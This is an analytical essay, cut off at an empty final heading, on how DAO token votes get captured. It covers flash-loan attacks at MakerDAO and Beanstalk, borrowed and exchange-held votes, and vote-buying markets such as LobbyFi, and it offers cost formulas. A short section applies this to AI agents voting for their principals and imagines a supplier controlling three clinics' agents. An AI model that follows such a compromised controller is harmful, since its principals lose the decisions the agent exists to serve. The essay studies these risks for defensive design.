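# How Collective Governance Gets Captured, in Blockchain Organisations and among AI Agents

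## How a token vote works and what it means to capture one

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that keeps its rules and money in programs on a blockchain and changes them by a vote of its members. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single operator can alter an entry. DAOs run lending services, currency exchanges and grant funds. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), an ETH Zurich survey of attacks on DAOs, cites an estimate of more than $30 billion for DAOs' combined treasuries.

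Members vote with governance tokens, which usually carry one vote each. Founders typically give some to early users and set some aside for developers and investors, and from then on anyone can buy or sell them on the open market. *A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2025) compares these tokens to company shares. Shareholders of an American company vote at meetings, and the proposals they make are usually only advisory. Most DAOs have no board and no meetings. Members make proposals all year round, and when the vote takes place on the blockchain, a program carries out the result. Han, Lee and Li also warn against taking the word "decentralised" too literally, because ordinary companies often do much of a DAO's work.

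An outsider can take over a DAO without breaking any of its rules, because the votes are for sale and the result can take effect automatically. This has happened repeatedly, and the public record of the transactions is worth reading for anyone who plans to let groups of AI agents make decisions by vote.

### One proposal from start to finish

OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, the guide to a popular set of voting programs, works through an example in which a member wants the DAO to pay a team of developers from its treasury. The proposal consists of a description in ordinary language and a list of actions, here a single transfer to the team's account, and only the actions have any effect.

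On Compound, a lending service whose members vote with a token called COMP, a member needs 25,000 COMP of voting weight to make a proposal. This threshold keeps out spam. Others then have two days to read the proposal. At the end of that delay, the program takes a snapshot of every account's voting weight, which it uses for the whole vote. Tokens bought after the snapshot don't count on that proposal. Without a snapshot, a holder could vote, send the tokens to a second account and vote again.

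Voting lasts three days. The proposal passes if more votes favour it than oppose it and at least 400,000 votes, the quorum, are in favour. It then enters a timelock, a forced wait of two days that gives users who dislike the decision time to take their money out. After that, anyone can trigger execution, which pays the developers their grant. The whole process takes at least a week. Until execution, the proposer can cancel the proposal, and so can anyone else if the proposer's voting weight has fallen below the threshold.

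DAOs set these numbers differently. Uniswap's *Governance Process*, which describes the rules of a large currency exchange as of April 2026, puts a week of forum discussion and a five-day opinion poll before the binding vote. A two-day delay, seven days of voting and a two-day timelock bring the minimum time for a proposal to 23 days. Feichtinger's group found that across DAOs, forum debates and opinion polls are often only social conventions, and the final vote is often the only obligatory step.

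Quorums also vary in size and in which votes count towards them. OpenZeppelin's example sets the quorum at 4% of all tokens, which it describes as the usual figure, and counts abstentions. Uniswap's *Glossary* gives a quorum of 40 million votes, and only votes in favour count. Company bylaws generally require a majority of the voting shares, which DAOs could seldom reach because few holders vote.

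*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries and found that 24 of them vote on a website called Snapshot instead of on the blockchain. Voting there is free, but the result is not binding by itself. A small committee that jointly holds the necessary keys has to carry it out, and can decline. In a DAO that votes on the blockchain, a proposal that meets the written conditions goes through, even if it is malicious, unless someone has the power to cancel it.

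### Counting tokens instead of people

A blockchain account has an address and a balance but no name attached, and one person can open as many accounts as they like. If every account had one vote, a person could get more votes by opening more accounts. Accounts that look independent but belong to one party are called Sybil identities. Counting tokens instead of accounts removes their advantage, since 10,000 tokens carry 10,000 votes whether they sit in one account or in a hundred. The drawback is that people who can afford more tokens get more votes.

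Some DAOs have tried to soften that with rules under which weight grows more slowly than holdings. In quadratic voting, for instance, an account's weight is the square root of its tokens. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) analyses what happens when a large holder splits up. Someone who spreads *a* tokens evenly over *n* accounts gets a total weight of

n × √(a/n) = √(n × a),

which rises with every account added. With 10,000 tokens, one account yields 100 votes, a hundred accounts yield 1,000, and ten thousand accounts yield 10,000, exactly what a plain token count would have given. The only brake is expense: a one-off cost of setting up the split, then a fee for moving tokens into each account and another for voting from it. Where those fees are small, the square root restrains only the large holders who do not bother to split.

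Most holders do not want to study proposals, and delegation lets them pass the job on. A holder names a delegate, who votes with the weight of the holder's tokens. The holder keeps the tokens and can sell them or change delegates at any time. In many DAOs, tokens without a delegate carry no vote, so holders who want to vote themselves must first name their own account as the delegate. They must do this before the snapshot, so a holder who has never delegated and hears of a bad proposal after voting has begun cannot vote against it.

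### What counts as capture

Capture means gaining control of a group's decisions through its own voting rules, for ends its members would reject if they were informed and present.

The first half separates capture from the exploitation of a software bug. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund and one of the first organisations of this kind, to repeat the same withdrawal and take about $50 million without a vote. Most of the Ethereum community then moved to a new version of the blockchain that reversed the theft. Pahari and his co-authors, by contrast, describe attacks that would work even if the code had no bugs. *DAO governance attacks, and how to avoid them*, published by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a venture capital firm, describes the same kind of attack, in which the attacker acquires votes legitimately, for example by buying tokens,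 and uses them to manipulate the system for private benefit.

Buying is only one route to capture. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) defines capture as any situation in which a comparatively narrow set of actors can steer outcomes, block corrections or determine which issues come to a binding decision. They can gain that influence through delegation, temporary payments to voters or a privileged role in carrying decisions out. Controlling the agenda can be enough, even before anyone votes. This definition is broader than the one above because it doesn't consider what the group would have wanted, so it includes cases where the narrow set of actors does what the members would choose.

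The second half of the definition separates capture from a majority decision that other people dislike. The members of DigixDAO once voted to dissolve it and return the treasury to the token holders, because the treasury was worth more than all the tokens together. Feichtinger's survey does not class this as an attack, because every holder received a share in proportion to their tokens. It would have been an attack if a 51% majority had voted to divide the money only among themselves.

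Proportional shares are a good test of capture when a vote decides who gets money, but a weaker test for other votes. In October 2026 Abracadabra, a DAO behind a digital currency that had long since lost its peg, voted to wind itself down. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the proposal passed on the second attempt, after the quorum was cut from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth about $26,000. Perhaps the members had lost interest and the lower quorum simply let the organisation close, or perhaps a few holders got a result that the rest would have refused. The tally is consistent with both explanations, because the definition of capture depends on what the people who did not vote wanted.

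As a16z crypto points out, a buyer who believes in a project and one who means to loot it will both pay rising prices for large quantities of tokens. Observers therefore can't tell them apart beforehand from their market behaviour.

### When capture pays

If intentions are invisible, a DAO can at least look at incentives. The a16z crypto framework treats a system as secure when an attacker's profit would be negative, and sets the value of an attack against the cost of acquiring votes and the cost of using them. With resale of the tokens added, capture pays when

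V > (A − R) + E,

where V is the value that a vote can reach, A is what the attacker spends on votes, R is what the tokens fetch afterwards, and E covers everything else, such as fees, waiting and legal risk.

A hypothetical DAO has 10 million tokens, priced at $1 each, and a treasury of $2 million in ordinary currency. Holders usually vote with 5% of the tokens, or 500,000. An attacker could buy slightly more than that for about $0.5 million, a quarter of the treasury's value, and outvote all the usual voters combined. A 4% quorum would not prevent this, because the attacker's own votes would meet it.

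The $0.5 million figure is a crude estimate, and the attacker's actual cost could be higher or lower. Buying 5% of all tokens in a hurry drives the price up, and at an average of $4 per token the attacker would spend the full $2 million and gain nothing. But if the attacker bought at the original price and could resell the tokens for 40 cents each after the raid, they would recover $200,000, reducing the net cost to $0.3 million. The largest uncertainty is how many tokens other holders will vote against the proposal. If they voted 2 million instead of 500,000, the attacker would need more than 2 million, which would eliminate the profit before any resale. The $0.5 million estimate therefore holds only if the other holders remain inattentive.

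The treasury's contents also matter. Many DAOs hold much of their wealth in their own governance token, whose price would probably collapse after a successful raid. Feichtinger and colleagues compared treasuries with the value of delegated tokens in 26 DAOs in early 2024 and found that the treasury was quite often worth more. This was rarely the case when they excluded each DAO's own token from the treasury.

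Existing holders might also attack without buying more tokens. Suppose the delegated tokens are worth D and the treasury, excluding governance tokens, is worth T. A bare majority of the delegated tokens is worth about D/2. If the holders of that majority voted to give themselves the treasury and their tokens became worthless as a result, they would still profit whenever T exceeded D/2. A few DAOs in the sample were near that threshold or had crossed it in the past, though the survey found no case of holders attempting such an attack.

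### Twenty-eight incidents

The same survey gathered 28 real incidents from papers, audits, news reports, social media and conversations with specialists, and sorted the techniques into four groups. Fourteen incidents involved token control, in which someone holds, buys or borrows enough tokens to win. Nine involved weaknesses in how people interact with the software, such as a description that does not match the proposal's code, or a voting website that submits the wrong choice. Another nine involved flaws in code, either in the voting programs or in services connected to them. Four involved bribery, in which someone pays for votes without buying the tokens. The counts add up to more than 28 because eight incidents combined more than one technique.

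These are only the cases that became public, and some may have been accidents, so the counts do not measure how likely a particular DAO is to be attacked. Bribery is probably undercounted, since both sides have reason to keep quiet.

Pahari's team identified 16 of the same 28 cases that a different governance design would have prevented. Ten were acquisitions of tokens. The other six came from bugs in the voting contracts, which is hard to reconcile with the team's own description of governance attacks as attacks that bug-free code would still allow. They excluded bribery because, they argued, no voting system could rule it out. Bribery is still capture if the bribed votes pass something that the members would otherwise have refused.

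Auditors mostly looked at code, so a DAO could pass an audit and still be cheap to take over. Audits had found only a few critical weaknesses, which limits the comparison, but nearly all of them belonged to the code group. Feichtinger and colleagues saw the same focus on code in audits that had found nothing critical.

### Decisions that AI agents share

An AI agent is software built on a language model that acts towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A decision procedure shared by AI agents is a rule that combines several agents' choices into one action that affects all their principals. Suppose five clinics buy their supplies together, and each has an agent that compares offers. Every Monday the five agents vote, and a payment program sends the week's budget to the supplier with the most votes. This vote involves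 no tokens that someone could buy on an exchange, but a supplier who gained control of three agents would still win the order every week under the clinics' own rules, and the payment program would detect no fault.

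## Votes cast with borrowed tokens

A voting program checks which account holds a token, or whom that account has named as delegate. It doesn't check who will bear the loss if the token's price falls. Someone who borrows tokens can therefore vote with them while the lender carries that risk. An attacker who buys votes loses A − R, the gap between what the tokens cost and what they fetch after the raid. A borrower hands back the same number of tokens whatever they are then worth, so the loss shrinks to the cost of the loan, F, and capture pays when

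V > F + E.

A collapse in a DAO's token price won't necessarily ruin a voter who borrowed the tokens. Voters have obtained this kind of voting power through flash loans, through ordinary loans against collateral, and by holding tokens that belong to an exchange's customers.

### Loans that last one transaction

A single blockchain transaction can contain many steps, and either all of them take effect or none do. A flash loan relies on this. The borrower takes the money, uses it and repays it within one transaction, and if the repayment is missing, the whole transaction is void. *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi* (2023), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, explains that the borrower then never receives the loan. The lender needs no collateral and need not know who the borrower is. A failed attempt costs only the network's processing fee, because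 lenders charge commission only on loans that go through.

In March 2020 OpenZeppelin suggested that attackers would target votes next. A developer had already shown how an attacker with $20 million could take $340 million from MakerDAO, which issues a digital currency called DAI, and the attacker could now borrow the $20 million through a flash loan. Researchers had privately warned MakerDAO of a similar attack that February, according to Feichtinger and colleagues.

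The first known use was in October, by B.Protocol, a startup that wanted access to MakerDAO's price data. The Block's *MakerDAO issues warning after a flash loan is used* dates the startup's proposal to 23 October. Three days later, B.Protocol took a flash loan of ether, the main currency on Ethereum, and used it as collateral to borrow 13,000 MKR, MakerDAO's governance token, worth about $7 million. It voted for its own proposal, scheduled the execution and returned everything, all in one transaction. B.Protocol's founder, Yaron Velner, told CoinDesk that the team was tired of waiting and curious whether the method would work, and that the result would probably have been the same without it. MakerDAO also thought the proposal might have passed anyway, so this was probably not capture. In the forum thread *[Urgent] Flash Loans and securing the Maker Protocol*, Velner said he regretted not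 reporting the weakness more responsibly.

MakerDAO's *Maker DsChief 1.2 Governance Security Update Requires MKR Holder Actions* (2020) describes the response. Holders lengthened the wait between approval and execution from 12 hours to 72. They also gave up two emergency powers they could use by vote without waiting, which were freezing price data and stopping forced sales of borrowers' collateral. The lasting fix was a new voting contract that does not release tokens in the same block in which the voter deposited them. A block is a batch of transactions added to the ledger together. A flash loan cannot stay open into the next block, so a borrower who voted with the tokens could not withdraw them in time to repay it.

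### Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a digital currency, the Bean, with a target price of one dollar. Users who deposited Beans or certain other assets in its central fund received voting weight, called Stalk. An emergency function would immediately execute any proposal at least 24 hours old if holders of two-thirds of all Stalk supported it.

Beanstalk's three creators described the attack at a public meeting on the day it happened, 17 April 2022. An unknown person had deposited about 212,000 Beans, enough to exceed the 0.1% of Stalk needed to make a proposal, and on 16 April had submitted two proposals that looked like donations to Ukraine. Just over 24 hours later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans, converted it into assets that the fund accepted, and deposited them, which immediately produced Stalk. The creators put the attacker's share of Stalk at 67%, while Jon Stephens,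 head of the security firm Veridise, puts it at about 79% (Stephens, in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*). Either share was more than the two-thirds needed for the emergency function to execute the attacker's proposal, which emptied the fund. The attacker then repaid the loans. Everything from the borrowing to the repayment took less than 13 seconds, according to The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million*.

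Feichtinger's survey puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the development team's statement two days after the attack, values the stolen assets at $77 million. The creators explained that the larger total included the Beans in the system and the smaller one did not. Beans lost 90% of their price after the attack, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. Stephens instead attributes the difference to loan repayments and trading costs, which is less convincing because the borrowed billion was never part of Beanstalk's funds.

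The loans were cheap. A participant in the MakerDAO thread said that Aave, the lending service that Beanstalk's attacker later used, charged a 0.09% fee for flash loans. At that rate, borrowing $1 billion would cost $900,000, a little over 1% of the attacker's profit.

This worked only because several rules combined. Anyone with a small deposit could make a proposal, and a proposal could do anything with the fund's assets. New deposits carried votes immediately. The emergency function counted those votes at execution, with no wait afterwards. Stephens notes that Beanstalk's ordinary route was safer on this point because voting closed before execution, so late deposits had no effect.

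The 24-hour wait did little good because the attacker held only a small share of the votes during it and gained a majority afterwards. The creators noticed the proposals and thought them strange, but believed that the voting system was secure. They could pause Beanstalk and switch off its voting, but did so only after the money was gone. A wait between counting the votes and carrying out the proposals would have given them a chance to act in time.

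Users had raised the danger before the attack. The Verge found that one wrote in Beanstalk's chat in February 2022 that the rules did not account for flash-loan attacks on votes. The developers replied from their account that such manipulation was no concern until people could trade Stalk. But an attacker could get Stalk without buying it, by depositing borrowed assets. Beanstalk's auditor, Omniscia, later said that the exploited code differed from the code it had checked. The developers answered that the emergency function had been there since launch.

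Stephens also notes that the loan made the attack cheap but was not necessary for it. A rich enough depositor could have done the same with their own money.

### Fixing the weight before the vote

In its summary of the attack, which The Paypers quotes, the project blamed the lack of a "flash loan resistant measure" of support. A snapshot provides one because it records balances at the end of a block, after the borrower has repaid any flash loan.

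The timing of the snapshot matters too. Feichtinger and colleagues describe an audit of a voting system called Snapshot X, in which the snapshot was taken one block before the proposal appeared. Only the proposer knew when that would be, and could buy or borrow tokens for just that block. The developers moved the snapshot to just before voting opens, which can be days after the proposal. A one-block delay between proposal and snapshot is enough to stop a flash loan, and several of the 26 DAOs in the survey had a delay of that length. But it leaves other holders almost no time to delegate their tokens and vote against a bad proposal. Compound's two-day delay is much safer for them. Stephens adds that each vote must use only one snapshot, or the same tokens may count twice in different accounts.

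None of the survey's 28 incidents, the latest of which dates from March 2024, involves a flash loan capturing a DAO that used snapshots properly. Flash loans figured in the votes at MakerDAO and Beanstalk, where both systems counted the tokens present at the moment of voting. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) calls Beanstalk's voting "snapshot-based", which would make it a counterexample, but the accounts by Stephens and by Beanstalk's creators contradict this. The paper also mentions a 2024 theft from a project called XToken, in which attackers approved a transfer with borrowed tokens. It does not explain how XToken counted votes, so we cannot tell whether this case is a counterexample. The better reason to trust snapshots is that a flash loan cannot affect a balance recorded in an earlier block.

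### Loans that last for days

An ordinary loan can stay open across the snapshot, and then every borrowed token counts in full. The borrower has to deposit collateral, usually worth more than the tokens, but gets it back on returning them. Suppose someone borrows $10 million of governance tokens for ten days at 5% a year. The interest is

$10,000,000 × 0.05 × 10/365 ≈ $13,700.

Snapshots therefore stop people who have no capital, but someone with $15 million to put up as collateral can still rent votes for very little if lenders offer enough tokens. Vote markets, which rent out votes without transferring the tokens, remove the need for collateral.

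The best-known suspected cases involve Justin Sun, founder of the Tron blockchain, and a digital dollar called TUSD. CoinDesk's *Tron's Justin Sun Accused of 'Governance Attack' on DeFi Lender Compound* (2022) bases its account of the first case on a contributor to GFX Labs, a firm that follows DAO votes. According to the contributor, Sun borrowed a large amount of MKR in January 2022, presumably to support a poll on a facility for exchanging TUSD and DAI at a fixed rate. After others noticed the loan, he returned the tokens without having voted, and the poll failed. A TUSD representative said the company had not known of Sun's actions.

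The second case came soon afterwards at Compound. On 3 February Sun's wallet borrowed 99,000 COMP, worth more than $13 million, and later sent 102,000 COMP to Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The next day an account that had received $9 million of COMP from Binance proposed that Compound accept TUSD as collateral. Binance pools its customers' tokens, so nobody can tell from the ledger whether the two transfers were connected, and the GFX contributor conceded that nobody could prove the account was Sun's. The proposal failed. Even if Sun was behind it, the loan was enough to put the question to a vote, but 99,000 votes were only about a quarter of Compound's quorum of 400,000, so the proposal could not have passed without other holders' support.

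Tally, which runs a voting website, reported in its newsletter that Sun had also used borrowed COMP for an earlier proposal to list TUSD without accepting it as collateral. Voters broadly supported that proposal because it carried little risk. Compound's rules expressly allowed users to borrow COMP, though many members objected to voting with borrowed tokens. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, denied that borrowing tokens to launch a proposal was an attack, and PYMNTS reported that Sun had discussed the move with the company behind Compound for months. These cases show that a rich borrower can force a DAO to consider a question, but neither the MakerDAO poll nor the Compound vote gave Sun control of a decision.

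In 2020, members of MakerDAO's forum had considered defending against such loans by making voters lock up their tokens for a day, a week or longer. Longer locks make the borrower pay more interest and give others more time to notice. One participant replied that longer locks would also deter honest voters who want to be able to sell, and that nobody knew how long a lock would have to be. MakerDAO dealt with flash loans first.

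### Tokens that an exchange holds for its customers

When people leave tokens with an exchange, the tokens sit in blockchain accounts that the exchange controls. The exchange can vote with the tokens or delegate them, even though the customers usually still think of them as theirs. It pays no interest and posts no collateral to use them this way, and the customers bear the loss if the price falls.

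Steem, a blockchain for social media, is the main case in which such votes were part of a takeover. Holders of its token, STEEM, elect 20 "witnesses" who run the network. In February 2020 Sun acquired 30% of all STEEM, according to Feichtinger's survey, and the witnesses responded by freezing those tokens. Each side then tried to install its own 20 witnesses, and Sun eventually won. Exchanges voted in that contest with STEEM their customers had deposited. The survey's brief account covers only Sun's own purchase, so it is hard to judge how much the customers' tokens contributed. Steem is only partly a case of borrowed votes, because Sun had bought a large bloc himself.

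In October 2022 Binance delegated Uniswap governance tokens (UNI) that it was holding for its users. Binance said that the delegation was an accident and that it does not vote with users' tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues list the episode among incidents that may have been unintentional. No capture followed, but Binance had gained voting weight in one of the largest DAOs without buying or borrowing tokens to vote with.

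### Counting how long someone has held the tokens

Wango and colleagues propose replacing the single snapshot with a series of them. An account's voting weight would be a weighted sum of its past balances,

p = w₀t₀ + w₁t₁ + … + wₘtₘ,

where tᵢ is the account's balance in snapshot i and wᵢ is the importance of that snapshot. One of the paper's examples gives five snapshots, from oldest to newest, the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Someone who held 1,000 tokens throughout would have 1,200 votes. Someone who borrowed 1,000 tokens just before the newest snapshot would have 100, and would need to borrow 12,000 to draw level.

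The paper includes no tests of the scheme. It argues from past cases and leaves the best choice of weights to future work. The scheme does defeat flash loans, as the paper claims, but so does a single snapshot. It could improve on a single snapshot only against longer loans, where it is less practical than the paper's example suggests. The scheme takes a snapshot in every block, and Ethereum adds about 7,000 blocks a day, so five snapshots cover roughly a minute. To make a ten-day loan expensive, the weights would have to cover at least about 70,000 blocks. The paper acknowledges that storage grows with the number of snapshots multiplied by the number of accounts.

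Newcomers would also have little say, which discourages people from buying the token. To soften this, the paper suggests that a DAO could shift weight towards recent balances, for example with weights of 0, 0, 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. A borrower who appears only in the newest snapshot would then get 26% as many votes as a steady holder, compared with 8% in the first example. The community or a central third party would choose the weights, so whoever controlled that choice could make it easier again to vote with borrowed tokens.

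Longer holding periods do not stop an exchange from voting with its customers' tokens. Customers may leave tokens there for years, and a rule that gives more votes to tokens held longer would give the exchange more votes than a recent buyer with the same number of tokens.

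## Markets that buy votes

Token holders who sell their votes keep their tokens, so they still lose money if a bad decision lowers the price. In a 2021 essay collected in *Proof of Stake*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explains why many would still sell their votes for far less than they would lose.

### Why small holders sell cheaply

Buterin argues that holders can easily separate a token's vote from its financial value. A program could take in tokens, auction their votes every day and share the proceeds among the depositors, who could withdraw their tokens at any time.

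Suppose a holder would lose L if an attack passed, and that p is the chance that this holder's vote decides the result. Voting for the attack costs the holder p × L on average, so they gain by accepting a bribe of B whenever

B > p × L.

Suppose a DAO has 10,000 holders, each with $1,000 of tokens that would become worthless if an attack succeeded. If one sale has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the vote, the seller's expected loss (p × L) is $1. Each holder therefore gains by selling for just over $1, and an attacker could buy half the votes for about $5,000, with $10 million at stake. Each sale also costs the other 9,999 holders an expected $9,999 in total, but the seller has no financial reason to consider that loss.

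An attack can be profitable even if it destroys much more than the attacker gains. In an example from Buterin's forum post *Votes as buy orders*, an attacker pays 1,000 voters 5 points each and receives 20,000 points, while the voters lose 100,000.

One reply to the post pointed out that p depends on how close the voter expects the result to be. In the DAO above, if every other holder voted by coin toss, the chance of a tie would be about √(2/(10,000π)), or 0.8%. A vote would then cost about $8 and half of them $40,000, which is still only 0.4% of what the holders would lose. If everyone expected a lopsided result, p and the price would both be close to zero. Only a holder who knows that the attacker is exactly one vote short should want the full $1,000. An attacker can avoid this by buying more votes than necessary, so that no single seller can change the result.

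The assumption of equal holdings is less realistic. *Voters' Preferences and the Willingness to Pay for Voting Rights* (Rossello, Balietti and colleagues, 2026) studied 39 financial platforms run by token votes and found that, on average, four voters accounted for half the weight cast on a proposal. In the example, someone with a tenth of all the tokens would have $1 million to lose and a much better chance of deciding the result. If that chance were 1 in 10, they would want $100,000 for their votes, while 1,000 small holders would sell the same number of votes for about $1,000 in total.

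The formula also leaves out loyalty and any reaction from opponents of an attack, who could turn out to vote or bid for votes themselves. But a small holder has little financial reason to pay for either.

Buterin asked why there had been so little outright bribery. He suggested that token holders felt loyal to their communities, that large holders with long-standing ties to each other owned many of the tokens, and that the markets for renting and lending votes were still immature. He expected the loyalty to fade and the markets to develop, and he thought ownership would have to spread for DAOs to become fairer. Holders who would refuse an obvious bribe might accept a disguised one. For example, an exchange could offer interest on deposited tokens and recover the cost by voting with them for its own benefit. Buterin still considered token voting vulnerable to capture in January 2026, according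 to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026).

There is some evidence that people value votes roughly as the formula predicts. Rossello's team examined more than 230,000 votes and calculated what each voter's tokens would have cost on an exchange just before and just after the snapshot. Only tokens bought before the snapshot would carry a vote, so the price difference is an estimate of the vote's value. This value was 16% lower where expected turnout was 10% higher, as expected, since a single vote is less likely to be decisive when more people vote. A voter's share of the total also added more to the value when the result was close. Voters who opposed the status quo valued their votes 14% more than those who supported it.

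The purchases are simulated, and someone who had held tokens for years paid nothing extra at the snapshot. Part of the link between a voter's share and the estimated value is also mechanical, because a larger purchase pushes the price up further. The study therefore supports the idea that p matters, but it estimates what votes are worth to people who use them, whereas Buterin's argument depends on the lowest price an indifferent holder would accept.

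### Votes on open sale

Some of the busiest vote markets sell votes on how to distribute rewards. Curve, an exchange for digital currencies, gives newly created CRV tokens to people who supply funds to its trading pools. Holders who lock up their CRV vote on how to divide these rewards among the pools, and longer locks carry more votes. Projects want a large share for the pools that trade their own currencies, because rewards attract deposits. A service called Convex collects and locks CRV from many holders, and lets holders of its own token, CVX, decide how it votes. On Votium, projects pay CVX holders to direct those votes towards particular pools, so a project can influence Curve's rewards without owning either token.

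Other exchanges have similar markets. One such market, Hidden Hand, had handled more than $35 million in payments, according to *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, a 2025 report by Colebrander and Nave for the news site DL News. Nineteen projects had joined Hidden Hand, including the exchange Balancer. Holders can choose among the offers themselves or let Hidden Hand vote for whichever pays them most. Hidden Hand takes 4% of what they earn.

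The p × L argument does not fit these votes well, because the rewards are split in proportion to votes. Every vote moves a small amount of money whether or not the contest is close, and a project can afford to bid up to that amount. Whether this is capture is also debatable, since the payments are public and many members lock their tokens partly to receive them. But a holder who votes for the highest bidder isn't judging which pool is most useful to the exchange, and the system favours projects with more money. Colebrander and Nave add that Hidden Hand could extend its service to ordinary proposals with little extra work.

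Paladin Lending already rents out votes on ordinary proposals. Holders deposit tokens in a pool, and a customer pays a fee to vote with some of them until the fee runs out. The customer needs no collateral because they never have access to the tokens themselves. A 2024 survey by Feichtinger and colleagues found that the pools held too few tokens for an attack using Paladin alone.

LobbyFi has sold much larger blocks of votes. It is active in several DAOs, mainly that of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, with ARB as its governance token. Holders delegate their tokens to LobbyFi. For each proposal LobbyFi lists, a buyer can buy the whole block of votes at a fixed price, or supporters and opponents can bid against each other in an auction. If the bids fall short of a minimum, LobbyFi abstains. Its staff choose the proposals and set the prices. If they consider a proposal harmful,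 they can refuse to sell votes on it and vote against it instead.

In early 2025 LobbyFi's share of the votes cast on Arbitrum proposals rose from about 1% to about 10%, after one account delegated 18 million ARB to it. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that in April a buyer paid 5 ether, about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million ARB. The tokens were worth more than $6.5 million, so the votes cost about 0.15% of the tokens' value. The buyer used the votes to support a candidate for a committee that oversees part of the DAO's work.

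In February and March, LobbyFi's fixed prices for a block of this size had ranged from 0.008% to 0.49% of the tokens' value. The price in the worked example, $1 for a holding of $1,000, is 0.1%, which falls within that range. This only weakly supports Buterin's argument, because LobbyFi's staff set the prices, not the sellers. The staff usually charged about 1% of what a proposal's beneficiary stood to gain. Where nobody clearly stood to gain, they tried to charge less than it would cost to get votes by other means, such as borrowing tokens.

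Ten per cent of the votes rarely settles a yes-or-no question in Arbitrum, because most proposals pass or fail by a wide margin and an ordinary one needs a quorum of about 130 million votes. Colebrander and Nave cite an estimate that an attacker would need around 200 million votes to overcome the likely opposition to a malicious proposal. LobbyFi, a smaller service called Event Horizon and the lending markets could together supply about 75 million.

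Elections are easier to influence. Colebrander and Nave describe a hypothetical contest in which eight candidates compete for five seats and the sixth-placed candidate has 0.16% of the vote. LobbyFi's votes would lift that candidate to fourth place and win them a seat.

### How Arbitrum responded

Arbitrum DAO's members have mostly tried to live with vote buying. In 2025 Entropy, a group active in the DAO, recommended dropping a "Responsible Voting Policy" because vote-buying services made it impossible to enforce properly. The DAO approved the proposal, *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures*.

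A later election for Arbitrum's Security Council tested whether delegates would respond to a vote purchase. The council is a 12-member committee that can make emergency changes to Arbitrum and veto proposals. One candidate, blockful, a firm that studies DAO security, bought LobbyFi's votes for about 1.4 ether. Within minutes, it announced the purchase in a forum post, *Governance Security*, and said that by default it would resign if elected. Delegates with votes left used them to push blockful out of the top six, and it did not win a seat.

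Several delegates praised blockful for exposing a known risk at little cost. Entropy said it did not object to selling votes as such, but accused blockful of creating the emergency it then wanted to study. It feared that rewarding the firm would encourage others to do the same. Another participant pointed out that even a prompt resignation would have created extra work for a committee that protects a great deal of money. blockful replied that it had raised the risk privately months earlier, without result. The defeat is encouraging, but delegates had been told exactly what had happened while they could still vote, and one of them noted that a real attacker might give no warning.

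The organisers of the 2026 council election at AGV, Arbitrum's gaming fund, proposed a more formal safeguard. A candidate who would have lost without votes from a vote-buying service would have to face a second vote of the whole DAO, regardless of who bought the votes or why. If members rejected the candidate, the seat would go to the next eligible one. A block of 10% can easily change the result of a crowded contest, but it matters less in a yes-or-no vote like this one. The policy works only if the organisers can tell which votes were bought. LobbyFi has promised to publish how it votes and the transaction in which each buyer paid, but a private buyer would have no reason to publish this information.

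### Do paid votes improve decisions?

Defenders of vote markets say these markets reveal what influence is worth and bring into the open deals that would otherwise happen in private. They also say paying for votes gives passive holders some income and draws unused tokens into the vote.

LobbyFi's record offers little support for the claim about prices. Its staff set fixed prices so low that few buyers used the auctions, where competing bids might have shown how much each side cared. Even a competitive auction would show only what a decision was worth to the bidders. In the worked example, the 10,000 holders could together lose $10 million, yet none of them would have reason to bid more than about a dollar.

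The income has also been small. Colebrander and Nave calculate that LobbyFi would have taken in 81 ether and given holders a return of 2.7% if it had sold its votes on every eligible Arbitrum proposal in the first quarter of 2025. Its actual sales at fixed prices came to 5.2 ether, a return of about 0.2%. A single account supplied more than 92% of the ARB, so most of the benefit went to one holder.

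Vote markets bring more tokens into the count without necessarily getting more people to consider a proposal. When LobbyFi fails to sell its block of votes and abstains, the abstention still counts towards the quorum. A proposal could therefore meet its quorum partly through tokens whose owners had no opinion and whose votes nobody bought.

The best example in defence of vote buying is Tribe DAO. In April 2022 an attacker stole about $80 million through its lending service, and members voted to compensate everyone affected. Citing legal risks, the core team then called another vote, and members narrowly reversed the decision. Two other projects, Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, had lost about $21 million between them. They publicly offered Tribe's token holders around 10 cents a token, or more than $9 million in total, to delegate their votes in favour of full repayment. The final proposal passed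 in September.

The payments may well have helped to restore the members' original decision, and the victims got their money back. But the buyers were among the victims, and they offered less than half of what they had lost. Nobody can tell from the result how many holders changed their minds because of the money. The offer was about 11% of the sum stolen, far more than the p × L argument implies. In the worked example, the cost was 0.05% of the amount at stake. The buyers may have offered more than they needed to, or holders may have wanted more than the formula's minimum.

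Colebrander and Nave also suggest that vote buying could have helped Aave, the lending service. In June 2023 its risk adviser, Gauntlet, recommended that Aave stop accepting more CRV, Curve's token, as collateral, because Curve's founder had borrowed heavily against his own holdings. Members refused, then agreed in August after a fall in CRV's price brought Aave close to large losses. An outsider might have bought enough votes in June to get Gauntlet's advice adopted. But in a vote market the decision goes to whoever will pay more, regardless of whose advice is better. The founder could have bought votes too, and he had far more money at stake than an outside expert.

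### Purchases that nobody can see

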